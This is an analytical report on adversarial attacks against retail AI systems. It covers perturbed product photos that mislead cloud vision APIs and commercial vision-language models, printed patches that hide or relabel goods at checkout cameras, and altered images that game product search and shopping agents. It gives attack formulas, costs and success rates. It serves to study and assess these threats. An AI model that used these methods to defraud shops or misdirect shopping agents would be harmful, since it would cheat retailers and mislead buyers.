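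A live service may also be harder to fool than these examples suggest. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested perturbations that people could add to their own photos to prevent face matching, and reported that they worked on Amazon Rekognition at most 74% of the time. Face matching is a different task from recognising products, so the exact figure doesn't carry over.

### What laboratory tests leave out

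Researchers have tested most published query attacks on open models rather than live services, hiding the model's weights from the attack program and counting its queries. Wu and colleagues argue that these tests give the attacker information that a real customer would not have. Their updated paper finds the same mistakes in well-known attacks and in work published as late as 2025.

One mistake is to skip the encoding step, in which JPEG compression would discard some of the perturbation. Some attack programs also use pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can hold. One of these is Bandits Attack, which refines the NES approach by reusing information from earlier steps.

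Resizing is a bigger problem for the attacker. Experiments usually alter an image that is already the network's input size, but a real service receives a larger image and shrinks it. Suppose a photo has 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and the model takes 224 × 224. Simple bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from at most four old ones, so it uses at most 224 × 224 × 4 = 200,704 of the million pixels. Changing any of the others has no effect, so an attacker who doesn't know which pixels are used will waste most of the queries.

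Wu and colleagues ran SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits Attack on 1,000 images, each from a different ImageNet category. They allowed a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries per image. They tested the attacks first in the usual laboratory setup and then through a cloud API, where they added the perturbation before the image was encoded and resized. Square Attack and Bandits Attack had much lower success rates through the API.

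SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images within 1,000 queries. Its success rate was also about 5% in the laboratory setting, so the low figure is not evidence that encoding or resizing stops the attack. NES needed a median of more than 11,000 queries for its targeted attacks, which suggests that a limit of 1,000 is tight for some methods. The evidence for the critique comes from the other two attacks.

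These results probably don't come from a commercial service, either. Wu and colleagues say they attacked cloud APIs but don't name a provider. They most likely attacked DeepAPI, a server they built themselves that offers three standard open models and that they describe as their solution to the mistakes. That makes the experiment a sound comparison of attacks with and without realistic file handling, but it doesn't measure how well Google's or Amazon's service resists them.

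An attacker can avoid some of these obstacles. Li and colleagues noticed that JPEG compression weakened their attacks, so they saved every picture as a lossless PNG, which the services they tested accepted. They also sent pictures of only 224 × 224 pixels, which need less resizing. But a marketplace may refuse a photo that small or compress it again after upload. The live tests of transfer attacks are harder to dismiss, because those pictures went through whatever processing the provider applied and still caused many errors.

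An attack also has to avoid detection, as well as survive the upload. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) judge query attacks by whether they withstand compression, evade automatic detection and escape human notice. They find that existing methods tend to do well on one of these at the expense of the others.

### The price of one altered image

Wu and colleagues put a typical query at 0.5 to 2 seconds and about $0.001. The table shows the resulting time and cost of an attack for their limit of 1,000 queries and for the median query counts of the NES attacks.

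| Attack on one image | Queries | Fee | Time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit used by Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | $1 | 8 to 33 minutes |
| NES with full scores | 11,550 | $12 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours |
| NES with the top label and its score | 49,624 | $50 | 7 to 28 hours |
| NES with the top label only | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 16 to 63 days |

These prices are per attempt. If SimBA works on 5% of images and uses all 1,000 queries each time, one success takes about 20 attempts, which cost $20 and take 3 to 11 hours. The NES counts come from a model without realistic encoding or resizing, so the real cost is probably higher.

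An attack could take less time than the table shows. Each NES estimate used 50 noisy copies of the picture, and because these queries don't depend on each other, an attacker could send all 50 at once if the service allows it. The 11,550 queries would then take 231 rounds, or about 2 to 8 minutes. In 2019, Li and colleagues found prices from $0.17 per 1,000 queries at Baidu to $1.50 at Google, and they ran all their experiments within the free allowances.

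Wu and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose a limited practical threat because producing many images takes hours. That holds for someone who needs thousands of altered pictures or who sees only labels. But for a seller with one valuable listing, $12 and an afternoon is very little. The shop may still be protected from that seller because it never shows its scores to outsiders, and it can easily spot thousands of near-identical pictures from one account if it checks for them.

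A transfer attack sends the target a single picture, so it has no query bill and leaves no such trail.

### Moving a picture toward another picture

To make a vision-language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini mistake a photo of wine for milk, an attacker alters the photo until several open image encoders give it an embedding similar to that of a milk carton photo. The attacker matches a target picture because these models describe pictures in free text and have no fixed "milk" score to raise. The attacker hopes that the commercial model's encoder, which outsiders cannot inspect, represents pictures in a similar way to the open ones.

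Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the attacker's goal as

maximise (1/M) · Σ sim(Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(x_target)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, δ is the perturbation and E₁ to E_M are the surrogate encoders. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker improves δ with the same small gradient steps as before.

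Recent attacks differ mainly in what they compare. M-Attack compares crops as well as whole pictures. M-Attack-v2 uses ten crops of the original at each step and adds two more target pictures.

FOA-Attack, short for feature optimal alignment, also compares parts of the pictures. An encoder divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. FOA-Attack groups similar patches into clusters, then matches the altered picture's clusters to the target's using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two sets with the smallest total mismatch.

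*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's newer attack, IAU-FOA. Ordinary optimal transport must match every cluster, even a piece of background that resembles nothing in the target, but IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for poor matches. It also optimises the perturbation on darker, brighter and differently tinted copies of the picture, so that the result depends less on exact colours.

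Jia and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the attack on 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models. The success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without the tinted and brightened copies, and to 69.2% without the matching of patches. Success peaked at 300 steps and was three points lower at 400, where the attack may have overfitted to the surrogates.

### Results on commercial vision-language models

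The main test used 1,000 pairs of pictures, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and five surrogate encoders. Each pair consisted of an original from a standard set used in research on adversarial examples and a random target photo from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each commercial model had to describe both the altered picture and the target in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack. Jia and colleagues added the last five models in August 2026 and compared fewer attacks on them.

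| Commercial model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 24.5% | 55.7% |
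| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 55.3% | 81.2% |

These rates are high for targeted attacks on models that the attacker never queried. The scoring method is unlikely to explain them, because two weaker attacks in the same test succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

The rates depend heavily on the attack and the model. The subtitle of the original M-Attack paper gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. The same attack succeeded 22% to 54% of the time on the newer models in this table, but newer models aren't reliably safer. IAU-FOA succeeded less often on the GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

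The choice of pictures also matters. On the six models at the top of the table, IAU-FOA averages 75.0% over 1,000 pairs but 85.5% in the experiments with 100 pairs. Jia and colleagues had tuned the attack's settings in tests with 100 pairs. Their image processing experiments also used 100 pairs, and JPEG compression lowered the average only to 80.3%.

Shahgir and colleagues attacked more recent models. Their method trains a small network, SPARK, to produce a promising first perturbation. An existing attack, PRAFAttack, then refines it on five surrogate encoders. The budget was again 16/255, and each row of the table covers 1,000 pairs. The scoring rule was the same but the judge was a different model, so small differences from the previous table mean little.

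| Pictures | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, categories that SPARK had trained on | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, other categories | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| ObjectNet | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% |

ObjectNet contains photos of household objects at odd angles and against varied backgrounds. It is probably the closest of the three sets to goods in a basket, and it gave the lowest rates on every model.

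Both groups allowed perturbations twice the usual size, which may well be visible on the plain white background of a product photo. When Shahgir and colleagues halved the limit to 8/255 in a test with three surrogate encoders, PRAFAttack's success rate fell from 61.6% to 22.5%. The version that started from SPARK's perturbation reached 25.4%.

Differences between encoders help explain why so many attempts still fail. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) marked the fifth of each picture that mattered most to a given model, then measured the overlap between models as the shared area divided by the combined area. SigLIP and a version of CLIP overlapped by 0.095, no more than the 0.11 or so expected if the areas were chosen at random. A perturbation concentrated where one encoder is sensitive can easily miss the areas another relies on.

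### Does a wrong caption mean a wrong product?

The tests on vision-language models do not by themselves show that a shop's software can be fooled, because the models only had to describe a photo briefly. A shop's software has a narrower task, such as matching a photo to a catalogue entry, and may also give the model a title, a price or a barcode. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Shahgir and colleagues measured whether a model picked, priced or bought the wrong product.

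The scoring rule is also too coarse to detect many retail errors. Jia and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore fine details and to give 0.5 to 0.7 when two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or lack some details. Descriptions of two flavours of the same crisps would probably reach that range even if neither image had been altered. This kind of test can detect wine being mistaken for milk, but not a cheap Merlot being mistaken for an expensive one.

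An attack also doesn't have to remove the original subject from the description to count as a success. The judge's instructions allow a high score when one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other. A caption that mentions both the wine and the milk might therefore count, although software that received it could flag the photo for human review.

The results still matter for a system that acts on the picture alone. If a model describes a bottle of wine as a carton of milk, a program that files photos by their main subject will probably file the photo under milk. If the program can also check a trustworthy title or barcode, it might detect the conflict. A shopping agent has less protection because the seller controls both the text and the photo it reads.

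The test can also record a harmful attack as a failure. A perturbation that made a model misread "500 ml" as "750 ml" could lead a buyer to the wrong offer, but the caption might still correctly describe a bottle of olive oil on a white background.

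## Can a printed sticker make a checkout camera misread a product?

A printed sticker can make a camera misread a product, but attempts to hide the product succeed far more often than attempts to pass it off as another one. The main evidence comes from photos sent to two Chinese shopping sites and from a mock store. No published experiment seems to have tried a sticker on a working checkout.

### What printing and filming do to a pattern

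Changes in viewpoint or lighting and printing errors all weaken patterns that work well as image files, according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026). To measure this effect on faint perturbations, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photos on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and ran the cropped pictures through Inception v3, the classifier they had attacked. The table shows the share of successful attacks for which the classifier gave the right label again after this process.

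| Attack | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One large step, any wrong label | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Repeated small steps, any wrong label | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Repeated small steps toward one chosen label | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Each rate comes from an experiment with 102 randomly chosen photos. Repeated small steps tune the pixels more precisely than one large step, and printing and photographing tend to destroy that precision. With repeated small steps at ε = 16, printing and photographing undid 40.4% of untargeted attacks on the randomly chosen photos, and 60% when the experiment started with images that the classifier had misread with high confidence. The last row of the table is the most relevant to a thief who wants an item read as one particular cheaper product, though even the images in that row that stayed misread did not necessarily keep the chosen label.

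Kurakin and colleagues also simulated each effect separately. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks built from repeated steps. This makes sense because brightening a picture shifts neighbouring pixels together, whereas blurring averages away the differences between them.

Printers also change the colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than those in the file, so a vivid green that a patch depends on may print as a dull one.

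Simulation predicts some of these effects better than others. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh placed a printed patch near a bottle, a cup and other objects to stop the YOLOv3 detector from finding them. Both in print and in simulation, the patch still worked when tilted by up to about 40°, but it stopped working when they rotated it by more than 20° in its own plane. Digital brightening hardly affected the simulated patch, but the printed one stopped working once strong light overexposed the picture. They had fixed the camera's exposure to produce this effect, which would be weaker with a camera that adjusts automatically.

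Simulated and physical tests differed most under coloured light. Schack and colleagues scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects correctly. The patch cut the score to 0.14 when the hue was changed digitally, but the score was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp, so a simulated test would have greatly overstated the threat in that room.

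### How attackers prepare a patch for the camera

An adversarial patch avoids some of this damage because its pattern is strong instead of faint. With M for the mask, δ for the patch and ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the patch formula from the opening section reads:

x′ = (1 − M)⊙x + M⊙δ

The attacker still has to deal with angles, lighting and ink.

The main remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of optimising the pattern for one exact picture, the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated ones:

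minimise E[ L((1 − M)⊙x + M⊙t(δ), y_target) ]

Here E is the average over random scenes x, random patch positions M and random transformations t, such as rotating, shrinking or darkening the patch. At each step, the program draws a new batch of these conditions, computes the gradient of the loss for each, and changes the patch in the direction that helps on average. Averaging tends to cancel out details that work only from straight ahead, so the patch accumulates details that work from most angles.

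Athalye and colleagues tried to fool an image classifier with 3D-printed objects that had a pattern over the whole surface. They had full access to the classifier. They simulated every rotation, lighting from half to double the normal level, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour channel. They then took 100 photos of each object from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photos and correctly in 2%. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. The remaining photos of both objects got other wrong labels.

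Averaging over more conditions usually requires a pattern that makes a larger change, and the pattern isn't guaranteed to work outside the simulated range. A shopper who simulates only an upright bottle has no reason to expect the pattern to work when the bottle lies on its side under a bag of crisps.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used the same averaging in *Adversarial Patch* to make a printed sticker that works in many scenes. In a demonstration, a classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues think that a classifier that can assign only one label learns to pick the most prominent item, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than real objects. An ordinary picture of a toaster at the same size was much less effective.

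That explanation applies less well to a checkout camera that uses an object detector, which can report the toaster and the banana separately, as Brown and colleagues expected. The sticker also worked less well on a phone app they hadn't trained it for, where it had to fill a large part of the picture.

Attackers usually add two penalties to the loss. Total variation penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Na and colleagues compute it as the average over the patch of

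√[ (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² + (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² ]

where p(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j. A fine checkerboard gets a high penalty and broad areas of colour get a low one. From a metre away, a camera would blend the checkerboard into grey anyway, so the penalty steers the optimisation toward shapes that the camera can resolve.

The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced it in *Accessorize to a Crime*, where they used it for printed glasses that fooled face recognition. They printed a palette to find the usable colours, and the score rises with the distance between the patch's colours and the usable ones. According to Shrestha and colleagues, studies typically use a generic colour list instead of measuring the printer.

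A printer's limited range of colours may hinder an attacker less than expected. Shrestha and colleagues optimised patches first with an idealised set of colours and then with the colours they had measured from their printer. Restricting the colours weakened the attack on some models but strengthened it on three of the six models of one type, by more than the variation between repeated runs. In their tests, neither less saturated colours nor a smaller number of colours explained this.

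### Early tests on grocery products

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, were among the first to attack automatic checkout with a patch. They used the 200 grocery products in RPC, the checkout dataset described earlier, but tested only photos of single products, with classifiers that give each photo one label. Their attack was untargeted, so any wrong product counted as a success.

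The researchers wanted one patch that would work on almost any product. They started with textures from photos that the model found hard to classify, because they expected these textures to lie close to a decision boundary already. They then optimised the patch on synthetic images, each generated to be as typical as possible of one product by the model's measure. Both steps require full access to the model.

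The patch covered about 0.4% of the picture (32 × 32 pixels out of 512 × 512). It cut the accuracy of ResNet-152, the network it was built for, to 5.42%, while three earlier patch methods left it between 20% and 39%. The textured starting point accounted for much of the improvement, because the same optimisation left accuracy at 17.67% when it started from a plain white patch. A patch built with only 100 of the products still cut accuracy to 7.23% on products not used to build it, so a thief wouldn't need a new sticker for each item.

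The patch's effect on other networks depended on how closely they resembled ResNet-152. With the same patch, ResNet-101 was still right on 22.24% of photos, AlexNet on 31.68% and VGG-16 on 73.72%. On VGG-16, the new method worked about as well as the original patch method of Brown and colleagues, which left accuracy at 73.82%. A sticker would be of little use for theft if the camera still recognised nearly three quarters of products. Liu and colleagues don't list the three networks' accuracy without a patch, so the exact size of each drop is unknown.

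Liu and colleagues then printed patches on an office laser printer and stuck them on four real products. They photographed each product from five angles and four distances between 0.3 and 1 metre, then submitted the 80 photos to the shopping platforms Taobao and JD.

| Platform | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 80 of 80 (100%) | 45 of 80 (56.25%) |
| JD | 76 of 80 (95%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

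One platform identified a carton of milk as decorations, and a plastic cup was identified as aluminium foil. In a second test, with 64 photos of four other products, Taobao identified the product correctly in 65.63% of the photos.

These results are striking for a patch built without access to the platforms' models. But Liu and colleagues report no plain sticker in the physical test. Their digital test did include a white patch, which shows how much damage comes from merely covering part of the picture. On a real carton, any sticker might hide a brand name or disturb the outline. Without photos of the same products with a blank sticker in the same place, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 100% to 56.25% came from the pattern.

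Four products is also a very small sample. Twenty photos of one milk carton mostly test the same carton, so the 80 photos aren't 80 independent tests. The 35 errors on Taobao could come from two products misread from nearly every angle or from all four misread from some angles, and Liu and colleagues give no breakdown by product. Even if the patch had worked on all four, and they were a random sample of groceries, it might work on only 47% of groceries. A patch with that success rate would still work on all four products about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

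The experiment shows that a sticker from an ordinary printer could sometimes disrupt commercial product recognition in 2020. It doesn't establish a success rate for groceries in general, and it is weak evidence about checkouts, because the researchers took the photos themselves and showed one product at a time.

### A mock store with real stickers

Na and colleagues used a setup closer to a real shop, with a webcam mounted over a shelf. They trained detectors on two sets of goods, 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit. They built patches to fool YOLOv5, which predicts boxes and labels in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Without patches, both detectors recognized these goods almost perfectly.

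Na and colleagues ran the physical tests only on YOLOv5, with real snacks and model fruit. For each set, they chose five objects, plus five target products for the creating and altering attacks. They ran each combination for 150 consecutive frames, or about five seconds of video, and varied the lighting, the angle and the patch size. The attackers knew the model's weights.

The table shows the average success rates on YOLOv5. The digital patches were grey before optimisation. For comparison, Na and colleagues also pasted in patches of random noise.

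| Goods and attack | Random noise, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, hiding | 33.6% | 91.1% | 69.1% |
| Snacks, creating | 0.3% | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| Snacks, altering | 0.1% | 17.6% | 10.1% |
| Fruit, hiding | 39.4% | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| Fruit, creating | 0.6% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Fruit, altering | 0.8% | 23.4% | 10.2% |

The printed and digital columns don't cover the same objects and targets, so the difference between them isn't due only to printing. Hiding works best and altering works worst throughout.

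Unlike Liu and colleagues, Na and colleagues included a control in the physical test. They put a printed noise patch on one snack and one model fruit, and the detector still identified the snack in all but 4 of the 150 frames and the fruit in all but 2. The optimised patches hid objects in most frames, which is good evidence that the pattern matters. But the control covered only two objects, and in the digital test, which covered many more images, noise alone caused a third or more of objects to go undetected.

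In the digital test on Faster R-CNN, noise patches made the detector miss 65.7% of the snacks, compared with 73.7% to 81.5% for the optimised patches. Covering part of the packet therefore produces most of the effect, and quoting the 81.5% alone would make the attack seem more sophisticated than it is.

### Why hiding is easier than relabelling

Suppose a detector scores each box by multiplying the probability that it contains an object by the probability of the label, and reports a product when the score exceeds 0.5. For the wine bottle, both probabilities are 0.95, so the score is 0.90. The label "milk" has a probability of 0.01.

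A hiding attack only has to lower one probability in this calculation, without making the model mistake the bottle for anything else. If the patch lowers the first probability from 0.95 to 0.50, the score for wine falls to 0.475 and the bottle disappears from the list.

An altering attack has to keep the first probability high, lower "wine", and raise "milk" from 0.01 to at least 0.53. Na and colleagues found it hard to raise a target label's probability from near zero past the threshold, so they gave that part of the loss double weight. Their altering patches often stopped the model from recognising the original product without making it recognise the target product.

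This kind of failure could still benefit a thief, because an undetected wine bottle costs less than one billed as milk. It is riskier if the cart has a scale, since the weight would rise without a new item on the bill. A successful altering attack would add an item to the bill, which would account for at least some of the extra weight.

Hiding rates are also higher because hiding is defined broadly. The formula that Na and colleagues give counts every missed detection of the correct product as hiding, which could include cases where the detector locates the product but labels it as something else. Altering counts only if the detector no longer reports the correct product and reports one specific other product instead.

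### Some products are much easier to imitate

Creating and altering patches had low average success rates, but the rates varied widely between target products. In the digital tests, the best creating patches succeeded 79% of the time for one snack and 100% for one fruit. The best altering patches reached 52.6% on snacks and 59.3% on fruit. In the mock-store creating tests, the patches for three snack targets and three fruit targets worked on most objects, while those for some other targets never worked.

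The same products tended to be easy targets on both detectors, even though the two detectors work differently. This suggests the cause lies in the training photos more than in either design. Na and colleagues suspect non-robust features, the faint but useful patterns described earlier. If photos of one brand of crisps contain the same distinctive texture, a patch can reproduce that texture without showing the rest of the packet.

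Colour seems to play a part too. During optimisation, the patches shifted toward the colours of the target product, whatever they looked like at the start. Na and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards a patch for matching the target's colours, which any shopper can see. This gave only small gains, raising altering on snacks from 16.5% to 18.0% and creating on fruit from 44.0% to 48.0%, so colour alone doesn't explain why some products are so much easier to attack.

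For a shop, the vulnerable products matter more than the average. One cheap product that is easy to imitate could let thieves underpay for many expensive ones. But they would still have to identify that product, which takes either a copy of the model or many trials in front of the camera.

### Without the store's model

Na and colleagues also tested two ways to attack YOLOv5 without access to its weights, both using digital patches. In the first, they built the patches on Faster R-CNN and tested whether they transferred to YOLOv5. In the second, they ran images through the target model, recorded the boxes and labels it returned, and used them to train a larger version of YOLOv5 as a copy of the target.

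| Goods and attack | Random noise | Patch from Faster R-CNN | Patch from the copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, hiding | 33.6% | 49.7% to 50.3% | 65.1% to 71.7% |
| Snacks, creating | 0.3% | 0.9% to 1.3% | 11.2% to 11.6% |
| Snacks, altering | 0.1% | 0.4% to 0.5% | 4.6% to 5.8% |
| Fruit, hiding | 39.4% | 54.9% to 55.7% | 61.8% to 65.0% |
| Fruit, creating | 0.6% | 0.7% to 0.8% | 20.6% to 21.0% |
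| Fruit, altering | 0.8% | 1.2% to 1.3% | 9.2% to 10.4% |

Creating and altering attacks barely transferred between the two designs, and their success never exceeded 4.4% even for the three easiest target products. Hiding attacks succeeded about 50% of the time, but noise would have achieved a large part of that.

The copied model greatly raised the rate of altering, to as much as 25.6% on fruit for the three easiest targets. However, the copy and the original were both YOLOv5 models that differed mainly in size, and both started from models that the same company had pretrained. A thief who doesn't know which detector a store uses might do worse. Making the copy also requires the detector's outputs on a large set of images, which a receipt doesn't provide.

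### Tests from 2026

Researchers haven't yet tested the newest patches at real checkouts, but two studies from 2026 are relevant. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's scores. It tries different positions, improves the pattern with the query method described in the previous section, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. In digital tests, it suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a detector built on a vision transformer.

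These high rates come from patches fitted to one image at a time. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this fitting helps, using simulated aerial photos of vehicles. With printable colours, patches fitted to single pictures succeeded on all 24 test pictures, while one patch meant for every vehicle succeeded on 41.7%. A thief can't fit a sticker to the exact frame the camera will record, so the test with one patch for every vehicle is closer to the conditions in a shop.

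MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch for a bottle and reported results for four conditions. Without the patch, YOLOv5 had detected the bottle with a confidence above 0.90.

| Condition | Label with patch | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottle, from the front at 40 cm | Chair | 0.59 |
| Original bottle, tilted 10° at 50 cm | TV monitor | 0.35 |
| New bottle 1, from the front at 54 cm | Bottle | 0.41 |
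| New bottle 2, from the front at 54 cm | Bottle | 0.81 |

The pilot study describes its tests on the new bottles as transfer because the detector put the box in the wrong place, but a checkout that counts labels would probably still have charged for both bottles. The study also didn't test a plain sticker for comparison. It used a general detector with a "bottle" category, whereas a shop's model has to tell one bottle from another and may rely on quite different details.

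Shrestha and colleagues show why the missing control is a problem. They compared each optimised decal with an ordinary design of the same size. Based on the rates they report for four detectors, the ordinary decal caused failures between about a third and nine tenths as often as the optimised one. On one detector, the optimised decal caused a failure in 5.3% of cases and the ordinary one in 4.9%.

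Their printed decals did not fool the detector in any of 21 pairs of photos of toy vehicles, taken at distances that match the simulated flights. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. The setting is very different from retail, since a drone at 30 metres captures much less detail than a camera over a basket. Patches work better up close. In the simulations, their success rate against one model that labels each pixel of a picture fell from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres.

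There is also little evidence on current detectors. Na et al. and MohajerAnsari et al. both attacked YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which are at least five years old. A newer detector might be harder or easier to fool, and the lower rate on YOLOS is a single result on one transformer.

### From a fooled frame to a stolen bottle

Na and colleagues report that hiding succeeded in 69.1% of video frames. A store combines many frames to produce a receipt, so the chance of a successful theft depends on how it combines them.

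Suppose a checkout looks at ten frames, and the sticker hides the bottle in each with a probability of 69.1%, independently of the others. If the software bills every product it detects at least once, the thief avoids the charge only if the sticker hides the bottle in all ten frames, which has a probability of 0.691¹⁰, or about 2.5%. If the software bills only products it detects in more than half of the frames, the same sticker and detector give the thief a chance of about 95%, because the sticker has to hide the bottle in at least five frames rather than all ten.

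Real frames aren't independent. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, because the angle and lighting have barely changed. In the extreme case, the patch works in all the frames of an attempt or in none, and the thief succeeds about 69% of the time under either rule. A second camera on the other side of the basket also changes the odds, because the sticker may not face it.

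The same caution applies to the 10.1% success rate for altering on snacks. The patch could have worked for a fraction of a second in every attempt, which a majority vote would correct, or throughout only one attempt in ten. The second is probably closer to the truth because success varied so much between target products, and a thief who knew which product to imitate could do much better than 10%.

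To estimate the risk of theft, a test would have to count whole purchases, in which a person puts the item in the basket, the system finishes processing the purchase, and someone compares the receipt with the goods.

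## Can a seller's photo mislead product search or a shopping agent?

In laboratory tests, altered product photos have moved products to the top of search results and made shopping agents pick the wrong item. The attacks worked best when the attacker had a copy of the model. In two studies from April 2026, attacks on commercial models ranged from having almost no effect to succeeding 41% of the time.

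A seller uploads the photo as a file, so even a faint perturbation isn't weakened by printing and filming, as a shopper's sticker is. The seller can't choose which products appear beside theirs, where their own appears on the page, or what the shopper asks for. But the photo stays online, so one successful alteration can affect many shoppers, and the seller can test several versions privately before uploading one.

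### Raising a product in image search

Embedding search ranks products by how close their photos' embeddings are to the embedding of the shopper's query photo. A seller can therefore raise a product's rank by altering its photo so that its embedding moves closer to those of the queries they want to target.

The rank itself is no use as a loss. It is a whole number that stays the same until the product overtakes another one, so it has no useful gradient. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, use the distances between embeddings instead:

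L(c) = Σ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)), summed over all queries q and all other products x

Here c is the seller's photo and d is the distance between two embeddings. Suppose the seller's lamp is 1.0 from a query and three rival lamps are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 from it. The first two rivals add 0.5 and 0.2 to the loss, and the third adds nothing. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to reduce the total loss of 0.7. When the loss reaches zero, no rival is closer to the query than the seller's lamp. To push a product down the list, the attacker reverses the sign of the difference.

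Zhou and colleagues tested this on Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 eBay photos showing 23,000 products. The attacker had full access to the model, a ResNet-18 network, and could change each pixel by at most 0.01 of its range, which is less than 3 steps out of 255. The table gives the product's average position as a percentage of the list, with 0% at the top.

| Queries attacked at once | Position after raising | Position after lowering |
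|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 99.3% |

For a single query, a barely visible change to the photo moved a product from the middle of the list to the top. With ten queries, the product ranked 2.6% of the way down the list. In a catalogue of 10,000 products, that is about 260th place, which few shoppers would scroll to. But the queries were random, so most had nothing to do with the product. A lamp seller who targets searches for lamps would start much closer to the top.

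A seller of counterfeits could benefit from altering a product photo so that it ranks lower in image search. If a brand owner searches the marketplace with a picture of the genuine product, the altered photo of the copy would drop out of the results. Other sellers seem to have no reason to lower a product's rank, since they can't edit a rival's photo.

The evidence is much weaker for a seller who has no access to the model. Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between networks only on handwritten digits, apparently with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The raised images rose from 50% of the way down the list to between 24% and 35%, which would gain a seller nothing. Their universal perturbation for digits raised new images to 18.5%, but they had access to the model. A marketplace's ranking also usually depends on titles, prices and sales, which the experiment did not include.

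### A sticker on the search photo

The person who takes the query photo can also disrupt a search. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary cartoon-like stickers and varied only their position and rotation. They tested this on a clothing search that has to find the same garment among 54,642 shop photos.

Their method needs only the search results. It starts with random sticker positions, keeps the ones that work best, and tries new positions near them. Because a search engine may not show its similarity scores, the method counts how many of the original results still appear after the sticker is added. This count can mislead in a large catalogue, where a search for jeans may return a different set of similar jeans. Wei and colleagues therefore search with each of the original results too, and add what they find to the list of pictures the attack has to keep out of the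 results.

After 343 queries, the right garment ranked first in 6.8% of searches, down from 64.2%, and appeared among the first 40 results in 36.0%, down from 93.8%. Wei and colleagues report no comparison with a sticker in a random position, so some of this drop may come from the sticker covering part of the garment.

The result shows that clothing search can be fragile, but not that a seller can promote a product. The sticker was on the query photo, not a catalogue photo, and the attack only had to keep the correct items out of the results.

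### Recommendations that use product photos

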